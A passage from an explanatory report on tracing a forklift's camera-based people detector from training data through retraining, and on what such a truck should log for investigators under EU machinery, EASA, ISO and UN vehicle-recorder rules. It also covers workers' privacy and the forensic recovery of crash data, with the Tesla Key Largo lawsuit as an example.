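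The developers also have to divide the images into separate sets for training, for choosing between candidate models and for the final test. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade magazine's account of the proposed rules, reports that EASA wants these sets to be independent. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if the developers divide them at random, the network is tested on near-copies of its training images. Dividing the frames by warehouse or by recording day avoids this.

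Next, the developers freeze each dataset and hash it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. The developers hash every image and label, list the results in one file and hash that list, so a single 64-character code identifies the whole dataset. A manufacturer could still alter the data and calculate a new hash, but it can rule out that suspicion by lodging the original hash with the notified body at the start. If a worker has her pictures erased under data protection law, the list also lets an assessor see which files have gone and check that the rest are unchanged.

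The training record covers the code and its version, the software libraries, the settings, the random seeds, the processors and the rule for choosing the final model. Developers often start from weights that somebody else trained on public images, in which case the record must also include those weights and whatever is known about the images. Provenance commonly has a gap here because the forklift maker cannot produce labelling records for images it never had.

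Even a perfect training record may not let an assessor recreate the weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 if the computer works from left to right, but 0 if it first adds the 1 to −100,000,000, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham et al., 2020) reports training runs repeated with the same data, settings and random numbers. Overall accuracy differed by up to 2.9 percentage points between runs, and accuracy on a single class of object by up to 52.4 points. In safety-certified machinery, such a class could be "kneeling person". Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training,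 but they should still archive the weights in case retraining doesn't reproduce them.

The developers then test the trained model against its requirements on the final test set, with separate results for each posture, distance and light level. Judging how much such a test can prove about the rate of dangerous failures is harder, and is discussed further under certification.

The model installed in the truck usually differs slightly from the one that passed the final test. To fit the model on the truck's small processor, a compiler typically converts the weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. If the steps between the available values are 0.004 wide, a weight of 0.0173 becomes 0.016. Most of these small errors cancel out, but they can still lower a score from 0.51 to 0.49, and if the braking threshold is 0.5, the truck then does not brake. The developers therefore have to repeat the final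 test with the compiled version on the real processor and compare the two sets of scores image by image. That test should also include the camera. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon et al., 2021) reports that when the same model ran on several phones, 14 to 17 per cent of nearly identical images in some classes got different answers on at least one phone.

Faults in tools such as the training software and the compiler could damage the model. Under the rule in EASA's paper, a tool may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked. A manufacturer that thoroughly tests the compiled model may therefore not have to prove its compiler correct, but it would need to qualify an automatic labelling tool if nobody reviews the labels.

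### One requirement, before and after retraining

The table traces one requirement through the chain for version 4.2 of the forklift's network. The last column shows the chain after the manufacturer responded to the accident by adding 3,000 images of people crouching in shelf-coloured vests and training version 5.0.

| Link | Record for version 4.2 | Work needed for version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The truck stops before it reaches a person in its path, in any posture | None |
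| Operating conditions | Indoor aisles, 50–500 lux, up to 2 m/s, people standing to crouching | Add clothing that matches the background |
| Model requirement | Misses at most 1% of kneeling or crouching people at 2.5–6 m | Add a separate limit for matching clothing |
| Data requirement | 8,000 training images of kneeling or crouching people | Add numbers for matching clothing, in training and test sets |
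| Datasets | Training set of 200,000 images and test set with 4,000 kneeling or crouching people, each with a hash | Label and check the new images, look for overlap, calculate new hashes |
| Training | Code, settings, starting weights, hash of the result | Repeat and record again |
| Test of trained model | 36 of 4,000 missed (0.9%) | Repeat in full |
| Test of compiled model | 38 of 4,000 missed (0.95%) | Repeat in full |

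Version 4.2 met its requirement and still failed to detect the worker. If only 12 of the 4,000 test images showed someone in a matching vest, the network could have missed all 12 and kept its miss rate under 1 per cent. An assessor who checked only whether each row of the table had an entry would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the operating conditions, because nobody had thought to include the vests, so the fix has to start there. A manufacturer that only adds the images and retrains will get a better network, but its file will contain no requirement for the next version to keep detecting people in these vests.

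The tests have to be repeated in full because retraining with the new images changes all ten million of the network's weights. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often show which other parts of the program depend on it and test only those, but no comparable analysis exists for a retrained network. Yan, Xiong, Kundu and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose version 5.0 misses only 24 of the original 4,000 people instead of 36, but version 4.2 had detected 14 of those 24. The average has improved, but if the 14 were all photographed in dim light, the truck would be more dangerous for a customer with a dimly lit cold store. The file should therefore contain an image-by-image comparison of the two versions as well as the new totals.

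It is better to keep the accident recording for testing and stage new scenes for training. Once the developers have trained on the recording, they can no longer use it to check whether the problem is fixed, because the network may have memorized that particular aisle.

A retrained people detector nearly always counts as a change that the manufacturer must clear with the notified body, even if every test result is better, because the manufacturer only learns this by doing the tests. If the table is in order, the notified body need not reassess the unchanged requirement and can concentrate on the new conditions, the new data and the repeated tests. The upload then goes into the five-year version log.

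The US Food and Drug Administration has a quicker procedure for medical devices. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan with its original application that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might create. If the agency authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application. The Machinery Regulation has no such procedure. A forklift maker that retrains its model every month would have good reason to want one, although such a plan only works for changes that somebody foresaw, so it would not have helped with the vests.

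### Where the European aviation rules stand

EASA has been turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says the specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements apply to aviation through the sector's own law, as they will to machinery. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to keep data traceable and check its quality. It also said that certified systems may not keep learning in operation, so developers have to train offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change. Under that rule, each retrained forklift network would need its own completed table.

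The proposal is not yet in force. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that in September the agency's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to them. A second proposal would fit the general specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said it was due in 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) appears to schedule its consultation for the first quarter, but the consultation had still not opened in September. The plan also schedules final decisions on the general specifications for 2027, and that date may slip as well.

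A forklift maker can borrow from the proposal, but its own product would fall outside it. The specifications cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them under their supervision, whereas a truck that brakes or keeps driving with nobody watching is closer to what EASA calls level 3, or advanced automation. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, also lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions. The draft third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, explores level 3, including operations with no human present, but it is guidance, not a rule. The most detailed public model of how to trace a network therefore does not yet cover networks that act alone, for which a machinery assessor most needs it.

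The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a more basic objection. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their "inputs, processing, and decision-making". Learning assurance deals with the inputs and makes the development process easy to track, but it doesn't make the processing inside the network any easier to understand. EASA accepts this, but it restricts how critical the AI's job may be and adds separate provisions on explaining outputs to users, which have their own problems. If the pilots' condition applied to forklifts, record-keeping alone would not get the camera network approved.

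### What the other standards add

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is the natural starting point for machinery because it builds on IEC 61508. It sorts AI by how much it influences safety and by how well existing methods can deal with it. In class I, the existing functional-safety standards are enough. In class II they are not, but developers can identify the properties the system needs and find other methods to show that it has them. In class III, no known methods are sufficient. A frozen people detector for a defined set of aisles most plausibly belongs in class II, and the steps of learning assurance are the kind of additional method that class II needs. But a technical report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it. ISO and IEC have been writing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, and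 a manufacturer should check its status before relying on it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Its most useful idea for the forklift is to treat a dataset as a safety-related product with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. Under that approach, someone would have had to consider, before training began, what could go wrong in collecting data on crouching people, and someone would be responsible for the dataset after the truck went on sale. The document doesn't cover warehouse trucks, but detecting a pedestrian from a moving vehicle is nearly the same task in a warehouse as on a road.

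The aviation industry is drafting a standard for learned systems, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It should eventually do for these systems what DO-178C does for code. The committee held an open consultation on the draft in August and September 2025, as EUROCAE announced in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has since listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a further committee meeting on 7 December.

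None of these documents is a harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation, so following them gives no presumption of conformity. They can still make an assessor's work easier by letting her judge the file against a published list of steps instead of having to accept the manufacturer's view of what is enough.

### Joining the evidence into an argument

A complete set of records can run to thousands of pages without showing why the truck is safe, so an assurance case sets out the reasoning. It starts from a claim, such as "the network detects people well enough for this truck in these aisles", divides it into smaller claims and supports each of the smallest claims with evidence. The best-known template for learned components is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous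 Systems*.

AMLAS has six stages: the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At each stage, developers produce particular records and fit them into a ready-made argument pattern. For the data, they have to justify claims that the images are relevant to the operating conditions, complete in covering them, accurately labelled, and balanced between the cases that matter. The forklift's 8,000 images of crouching people would support completeness for posture. A reviewer who looked for the same support for clothing would have found that part of the argument empty. This is the main advantage over a checklist, where "training data documented" would have been ticked despite the gap.

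*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson, Socha and colleagues, 2023) works through all six stages for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians by camera, and publishes the whole safety case. It shows that a small team can complete the process. However, the brake existed only in a simulator, where the developers could generate any pedestrian their data requirements called for. A forklift maker has to recruit real people and film them in the required poses and conditions, such as crouching in a cold store early in the morning.

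An assurance case can also end up merely defending a conclusion that everybody already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A forklift maker whose older trucks have had no accidents may be tempted to make the same assumption. One remedy is to spend part of the assessment budget on someone who looks for branches of the argument that have no evidence.

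### How well projects keep such records

Evidence from certified machinery is scarce because manufacturers rarely publish their files, but public datasets give a rough idea of how people usually document data. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) covers 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. Every suggested section was filled in for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. People evidently write documentation when they expect readers, which is mildly encouraging for certified machinery, where a notified body will read it. However, a filled-in section may still be wrong, and many of these datasets were hobby projects or student work.

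Heyn and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to the forklift maker's in *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors for Safety Critical ML Applications*. They interviewed ten practitioners in the car and telecommunications industries and identified 17 underlying difficulties with specifying data and monitors. The sample is too small to show how common each difficulty is, but the study suggests that the problem starts before any record-keeping, because a company that never specified its data has nothing to trace the images back to.

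Developers may also wrongly believe that a record of the settings is enough to recreate a model, which would give them little reason to archive its weights. In a survey that accompanied the training experiments, Pham and colleagues found that 83.8 per cent of 901 researchers and practitioners did not know, or were unsure, that identical training runs could differ because of the software and hardware.

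### What an assessor can check

With a good file, an assessor can verify a lot without understanding the network. She can check whether each safety requirement is linked to conditions, data and a test. She can pick fifty training images at random and ask for each one's original recording, the labeller's name and a record of the second check. She can also hash the weights in a truck on the warehouse floor and compare the result with the hash in the test report, which takes minutes and shows whether the truck has the same network that was tested.

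She cannot verify that the network learned to detect crouching people from the images of them. Suppose the manufacturer staged all 8,000 images in one test hall with a green floor. The network may have learned that a low shape on a green floor is a person. The records would be accurate, the number of images would meet the data requirement, and if the test images came from the same hall, the results would be excellent. She might notice the risk by reading where the images came from, which is a good reason to insist on provenance, but she could not determine from the records what the network had learned.

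The manufacturer can partly answer this by experiment, training five networks with the crouching images and five without. Several runs are needed because individual runs vary so much. If the first group misses about 1 per cent of crouching people and the second about 12 per cent, the images clearly matter to this training method. Even then, the result describes the method in general and may not hold for the particular network in the truck. The experiment also doesn't show whether the networks learned about posture or about green floors from the images.

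Other methods start from the finished network and estimate which training images most affected a given output. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated how the output would change if one image counted slightly more in training, without retraining the network. Accurate estimates would come very close to providing the missing link from behaviour back to data. However, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that the estimates were often wrong for deep networks and depended on details such as the number of layers and the training settings. An assessor can use such an estimate to decide which images to look at first, but should not accept it as proof that a data requirement produced the behaviour.

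## Deciding what the machine should record

An assessor cannot tell from the development file what the network learned, so a lot depends on what the truck records in service. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires data on the "safety related decision-making process" but does not specify which data. The manufacturer must choose the data before anyone knows which accident an investigator will need the log for.

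### What each layer is good for

The truck's camera delivers an image, the network detects the people and objects in it, a planning program picks a path and a speed, and the controller sends commands to the motor and brakes. The manufacturer can log each of these layers, as well as how the motor and brakes respond, the state of any safety monitor, what people do to the truck, faults, and the software version. The table gives an invented log entry for each layer during the accident with the crouching worker.

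| Layer | Entry from the accident | Audit question | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Image of the aisle | Why did it do it? | Whether anyone was in view, what she wore, whether the lens was clean |
| Detected objects with scores | Possible person, 4.1 m ahead, score 0.3 | What did it do? | Whether the network missed her or later software ignored her |
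| Planned motion | Straight on at 2 m/s | What did it do? | Whether the planner allowed for a person |
| Commands | No braking until she stands up | What did it do? | Whether to suspect the software or the brakes |
| Actuator response | Wheel speed, brake pressure | What did it do? | Whether the truck obeyed the command |
| Safety-monitor state | None, as this truck has no monitor | What did it do? | Whether a monitor was working and disagreed with the network |
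| Operator actions | No remote stop | What did it do? | Whether a person caused or could have prevented the event |
| Faults | No lost images | What did it do? | Whether broken hardware only looked like a missed detection |
| Software version | Version 4.2, threshold 0.5 | Was it built and updated as approved? | Which network made the decision |

Much of the log's value comes from comparing neighbouring layers. If the network gave a high score and no brake command followed, the fault lies in the software between them. Without commands, the log would show only that the network detected a person and the truck drove on, so the investigator would have to suspect both that software and the brakes.

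Object lists need some care because detectors normally discard most of what they find. A typical network proposes hundreds of candidates per image, and a filter removes those with low scores and those that overlap a stronger candidate. If the filter's cutoff is the braking threshold of 0.5, the log omits the crouching worker, and her entry looks the same as one for an empty aisle. The manufacturer can avoid this by logging the strongest candidates before filtering, down to a score of perhaps 0.05. The list will then also include a person whom the filter wrongly removed because she was crouching in front of a colleague.

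Recording the software version in every entry is useful even though the truck already has to keep a tracing log of uploads. In the earlier timeline, the manufacturer uploaded version 4.2 on the day of the accident. If the two logs run on different clocks, nobody can be sure whether the upload or the accident came first. A version number adds only a few bytes to each entry and identifies the software that was running.

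The image is the only layer of this truck's log that does not depend on the network. Everything else in it about the worker comes from the network's output or from programs that use that output. A truck with a safety monitor has a second independent source. If a laser scanner measured an obstacle at 4.1 metres while the network's score was 0.3, the disagreement would be in the log even if the truck had saved no images.

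### When to record

A continuous log takes entries at a fixed rate for as long as the truck is on. If it should have 15 entries a second and has none for two seconds, that gap points to a failure. An event-triggered log keeps data only when some condition holds, such as a brake command. It takes far less space, but a month without entries could mean that nothing triggered the log or that the recorder failed. The recorder should therefore write a short entry every minute or so to show that it is still working.

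A recorder that starts only when a trigger fires misses the seconds before the collision, which are mostly what the investigator needs. The usual solution is a ring buffer, a block of memory in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. When the trigger fires, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few seconds. Crash recorders in cars have long worked this way. The buffer is often in memory that needs power, so a small backup supply is needed to keep the data from being erased if somebody pulls the battery plug to free an injured person.

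The weak point is the trigger, which can miss cases where the network fails to detect someone. In the accident, the worker stood up, the score rose to 0.8 and the truck braked, so a brake trigger would have saved the whole sequence. Suppose instead she stays down and pulls her foot in as the truck passes. The score never reaches 0.5, the truck doesn't brake, nothing touches the bumper, and the buffer overwrites the images a few seconds later. Engineers who review a year of such records will see only the people the network detected in time and conclude that the detector works very well.

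The recorder therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the network. A contact switch in the bumper will catch most collisions, though no near misses. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and of European parts suppliers, calls sudden deceleration, the obvious alternative, an unreliable sign of a crash in heavy vehicles. The associations say it is too sensitive for storing data over several months. On a forklift it would also be too insensitive to detect a collision with a person. If a loaded truck of 5,000 kg hits a 70 kg person at 1.3 metres per second, the impact slows the truck by about 2 centimetres per second, which ordinary braking does in about a hundredth of a second.

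To catch near misses, a recorder could be triggered by a short time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. For a worker six metres ahead of a truck moving at two metres per second, it is three seconds. The European Commission proposed such a trigger for automated road vehicles in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It would work for the forklift only if the distance came from a separate sensor. If it came from the network's object list, the recorder would have no time to collision for a person the network had missed. With a separate sensor, however, the time to collision would also be short whenever the truck drove up to a shelf, so the recorder could log normal driving as a near miss.

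On a truck with only a camera, the manufacturer can set the truck to save a clip whenever a score stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for half a second. This would have caught the crouching worker, who scored 0.3, but would miss someone who scored 0.02. For such cases, the best remaining options are random samples and a button that workers can press to report a close call.

Random sampling can catch recurring misses even when it records only a small fraction of the time. Suppose each truck saves one 14-second clip an hour at a random moment, which covers about 0.4 per cent of the time. If a particular kind of miss happens once a day on each truck, a fleet of 100 trucks will catch one every two to three days. Somebody then has to review about three hours of footage a day to find it, or run a larger, slower network over the clips and check where its output differs from that of the network on the truck.

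### How much storage the images need

Suppose the truck has a 2-megapixel camera. At 3 bytes per pixel, each image takes 6 MB, and at 15 images a second the camera produces 90 MB per second. That is about 2.6 TB in an eight-hour day and 650 TB in a working year of roughly 250 days. Writing that much would also wear out the storage, since a solid-state drive rated for 1,200 TB of writes would last less than two years.

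The object list is much smaller. Suppose the truck logs twenty objects per image at 40 bytes each: 8 for the time, 4 for an identification number, 8 each for position, size and velocity, and 4 for the score. That makes 12 kB per second, or about 86 GB in a year of 250 working days, which fits on a memory card.

Several intermediate choices are possible. (The figures are illustrative, and a clip means 14 seconds of uncompressed images, about 1.3 GB.)

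| What the truck keeps | Storage for 250 days | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Every uncompressed image | 650 TB | Anything outside the camera's view |
| Every image, reduced to the network's input size of 640 by 640 pixels | 133 TB | Fine detail that the reduction removed |
| Compressed video at 4 megabits per second | 3.6 TB | An exact rerun of the network |
| Ten triggered clips a day | 3.2 TB | Whatever failed to set off a trigger |
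| Object list only | 86 GB | Whether the list was right |

With only the object list, an investigator can establish how fast the truck was moving, what the network's output was and how quickly the brakes followed, but not whether an object with a score of 0.3 was a crouching worker or a stack of boxes. She can't see the colour of a vest or a smear on the lens, and she has no images to test whether version 5.0 would have done better. She also can't confirm a false alarm, because an object with a score of 0.8 could have been a person or a coat on a hook.

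Compressed video restores much of this and needs only modest storage. A person watching it can see the worker, the vest and probably the smear. But compression changes the pixel values slightly, so the network may give a different score when an engineer runs it on the video. This matters if the original score was close to the threshold.

Most manufacturers will probably combine a continuous object list with clips. How much storage this saves depends on how rarely the triggers fire. A truck that brakes 200 times a day and saves a clip each time will store about 250 GB a day, a tenth of what it would store by keeping everything. If the manufacturer reserves clips for ten rarer events a day and adds the hourly random samples, the truck will store about 6 TB a year, less than 1 per cent of the full recording. However, a person whom the system misses and who sets off no trigger will be recorded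 only if a random clip happens to capture her.

### What the draft standards leave to the manufacturer

Two draft standards cover logging for AI systems in general. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes what logs can contain and how to design them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft circulated for comment, lists inputs (such as camera images), outputs, decisions, error messages, environmental conditions and snapshots of the system's state. It allows continuous, scheduled and event-driven logging, and groups triggers by whether they come from normal operation, automated monitoring or human oversight. The triggers include software errors, outlier inputs, suspected attacks and inputs outside the system's intended domain.

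According to a summary in *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the log must record each error's code, severity, time stamps and the component involved, along with what the system did to recover. This works well when the system detects the error. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, so a score of 0.3 for a real person counts. But the truck has no access to the true value, so it would not raise an error code for the crouching worker. An out-of-domain trigger would help only if a monitor recognised her image as unusual.

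Nearly everything else depends on risk. The manufacturer must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. It must log the relevant inputs and outputs at a frequency that is technically feasible and lets it manage the risk. The draft doesn't specify how many images per second to record, or how many seconds before an event. Instead, the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for logging, the precision of the time stamps, and any limits due to memory or privacy. It must also specify what happens when the log memory is full.

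An assessor can check these justifications. For the forklift, she could ask what evidence the log would hold if the network missed a person and the truck never braked. If the manufacturer had made the brake command the only trigger for recording, the log would have no record of the event.

As with the training data, if nobody considered vests that match the shelving during the risk analysis, the log will have no entry for clothing. ISO/IEC concede in the introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a strong argument for keeping at least some images, since an image preserves details that nobody thought to list.

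The European draft, prEN 18229-1, ties this to the AI Act. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and adds requirements on choosing events through risk management, monitoring after sale, what the companies using the system should be able to monitor, and the instructions for use. VDE also report that it distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes in its users or environment. For the forklift, new winter coats would be a change in the environment.

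Neither document was final by June 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The European catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of June 2027. Until the European standard is finished and the EU has formally listed it, following either draft gives a forklift maker no presumption of conformity.

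### What automated road vehicles have to record

Rules for automated cars are much more specific. UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and certain light vehicles, so it does not cover warehouse forklifts.

The regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted it would take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) formally notified the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

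The storage system keeps two kinds of data. The first kind is a list of time-stamped events, which mainly show who or what was driving. The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists the switching on and off of the automated driving feature, departures from the conditions its maker designed it for, and fallback responses such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. The second kind is a time series of closely spaced measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, that the system saves around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group later moved the guidance into an annex of the regulation.

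In the March 2026 draft, the field for whether images were compulsory was still blank. The correction in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The object layer was also still under negotiation that winter, when, in *DSSAD* (2026), the EC, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed amendments on "detected objects" and data precision.

Engineers disagree about how far back a recording should go. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends 5 seconds before the event, on the grounds that there were "no facts to support" the idea that a longer recording would change any crash analysis. That was a fair summary of experience with human drivers, but automated driving was not yet on sale, as the same document notes. It also points out that in a crash without a driver, the automated system could be the only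 witness. An investigator then wants to know when the system first detected the other person, which may be well before a human driver would have started to brake.

A forklift maker should record more than 7 seconds because the truck moves slowly. A car at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in that time, while the truck at 2 metres per second covers 14. Suppose the worker walked along the shelving 20 seconds before the accident, in the same vest, and the network gave her a score of 0.9. That would suggest the problem was her posture rather than the vest, but a 7-second recording would not include the earlier score. A 60-second buffer of uncompressed images takes 5.4 GB of memory, which is practical in a truck.

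Near misses are the main gap in the road rules. The working group left them to a second phase and noted in March 2026 that it still had to clarify the concepts and what they would contribute to safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until the rules cover near misses, a road vehicle that narrowly misses a cyclist it failed to detect may keep no detailed record of the event, even though such cases are some of the most useful to the manufacturer of a learned detector.

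### Working out a minimum

The regulators had a method for deciding which data to demand. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes a project by TRL, the former Transport Research Laboratory, for the UK Department for Transport. The team first listed the data in an automated vehicle that might be useful, and collision investigators divided them into "must haves" and "nice to haves". For each priority item, the team drafted a specification that weighed investigators' needs against the burden of recording, and used international standards to check that vehicles could supply the data. Finally, it set out how to use the recorded time series to compare the system's planned actions, its actual actions and its maker's safety claims.

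The result was a specification that the UK submitted to the UN working group. It combines time-stamped flags for events such as takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and severe failures with more detailed data recorded around a trigger. The detailed data cover the system's condition, its surroundings and what any human operator was doing. Chen and Hynd also explain that an ordinary crash recorder isn't enough because it typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so it may miss a collision with a pedestrian.

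TRL supported each priority item with worked examples of plausible incidents in which an investigator would need it. A forklift maker can do the same in an afternoon by asking, for each item, what accident the team could not explain if the log left it out. Without wheel speed, for example, the team cannot tell a stuck valve from a missing command. The team may struggle to think of an accident that it would need the temperature of the camera housing to explain, in which case it can leave that item out.

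The ranking depends on the investigators' judgement, which comes largely from crashes with human drivers. A harder test would be to give investigators a reduced record of an accident whose cause the testers know, and see whether the investigators can identify that cause. For learned detectors, the test should include some accidents in which the network reported nothing.

### The dispute over cost

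Carmakers and their suppliers accept the storage system in principle but want it to record less. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomed the regulation in *Shaping the standard* but warned that keeping "excessive or non-essential" data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and delay compliance along the supply chain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, made a similar complaint about a parallel UN text meant for countries that do not use the European approval system. It pointed out that this text came without a detailed cost-benefit analysis and, according to its preamble, without quantitative data on costs.

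The Alliance also worried that the data would add to a large body of evidence for American lawsuits. This worry explains some of the resistance, but it is a weak reason to record less, because an injured person would see the added evidence as an advantage.

In March 2026, the regulators' working group chose a rate of 10 measurements a second for ordinary crash recorders, rather than 2. Industry objected to the burden, but authorities wanted the extra detail for accident reconstruction (GlobalAutoRegs meeting summary). Notes from August on GlobalAutoRegs still list disagreements over recording rates.

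In the forklift example, about 0.7 seconds pass between the worker standing up and the impact. At 2 measurements a second, the log has one or two values for that time, too few to show whether the brakes came on after 0.2 seconds or after 0.5. At 10 a second, it has about seven. Recording a hundred 4-byte values ten times a second produces only 4 kB per second, so the extra data are negligible.

Industry's case is therefore weak for numerical data and much stronger for images. A fleet of 100 trucks would need about 65,000 TB to keep every image from one year. No authority has asked for that. Recording 14 seconds around a trigger is a compromise between the two positions, but nobody can say whether it is the right one without published costs. The people who negotiated it were also thinking of vehicles on public roads.

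According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working party on automated vehicles accepted that the main purpose of the data was to monitor safety and to show when the automated system was in control, with liability only a possible secondary use. That purpose favours the wider set of triggers, since a record limited to collisions gives an authority little information about how often near-collisions happen.

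### The people in the pictures

A truck camera that detects people also films them at work. This footage is personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to collect only what its purpose requires and to keep it no longer than necessary. A warehouse company will probably have to formally assess the privacy risks before it starts using such trucks. It can't easily rely on the workers' consent, because people seldom feel free to refuse their employer. In Germany, the works council also has a say over equipment that can monitor how employees behave or perform.

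Even without images, a log can reveal what individual workers do. An object list with positions and times can show that somebody spent eleven minutes at shelf 40 from 10:02, and the shift plan may show who it was. A manager could use a year of such lists to compare how fast people work.

The rules for ordinary crash recorders in cars avoid much of this by recording less. UN Regulation No. 160, as the European Union published it, leaves out the vehicle's location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. A forklift log needs dates, because investigators must match entries to an accident and the legal retention period runs from the day of collection. The newer road rules restrict access instead. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through a publicly standardised interface, but access to time stamps is subject to data protection.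 The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the parallel text opens the data to "authorized entities" without defining them. A warehouse worker could object to a forklift log on the same ground if the contract does not say who may open it.

Blurring faces is a common precaution, but it can damage the evidence. The network may depend on heads to recognise people, so a blurred image can produce a different score. The blurring software may also miss the same people that the truck failed to detect, which would leave faces visible in the clips of greatest interest. It is safer to encrypt the originals, use blurred copies for routine review, and require two people, one of them from the workers' side, to unlock an original.

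Deleting images quickly protects privacy best, but it can conflict with safety. If the truck overwrites untriggered images after a minute, they will be gone when a worker reports a close call at the end of her shift. Keeping them for two days takes about 5.2 TB per truck and gives her time to report it. The company can then keep the clip she reports and let the truck overwrite the rest, including images of people doing their normal work.

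## Reconstructing a decision after an accident

Suppose the truck saved a clip of the accident with the crouching worker, and an investigator with a legal right to the data arrives the same afternoon. She first secures the record, checks that it is complete and unaltered, and aligns the clocks of the different devices. She then confirms which software was running, replays the recorded inputs through it, and changes one input at a time to find what would have altered the decision. The order matters because a replay with the wrong weights can produce a convincing explanation of a network the truck was not running.

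### Securing the record

Using the truck after the accident can destroy evidence. If somebody drives it back to the charging bay, new images overwrite old ones, and a restart can clear the working memory or install a pending update. The investigator should have a technician disable the drive but leave the computer on. She then copies the entire storage, because an export through the manufacturer's software contains only the data that software finds. She hashes the copy on the spot and gives the hash to the manufacturer and the employer, so that nobody can later dispute which data she took. She should also ask for the copies on the warehouse's server and in the manufacturer's cloud, even if they ought to be identical.

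A lawsuit against Tesla shows why it matters to have more than one copy of the data. In April 2019 a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. After a crash, the car's computer normally packs its Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked for this data. Tesla searched its index by the car's computer number and the trip number, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

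The plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that the car had transmitted it after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that a self-described hacker working for the plaintiffs found it. Tesla had the data on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding the data and trying to delete it. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and ordered Tesla to pay the related costs (*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, 2025). Even by Tesla's account, a failed index search kept the data from the plaintiffs for well over a year.

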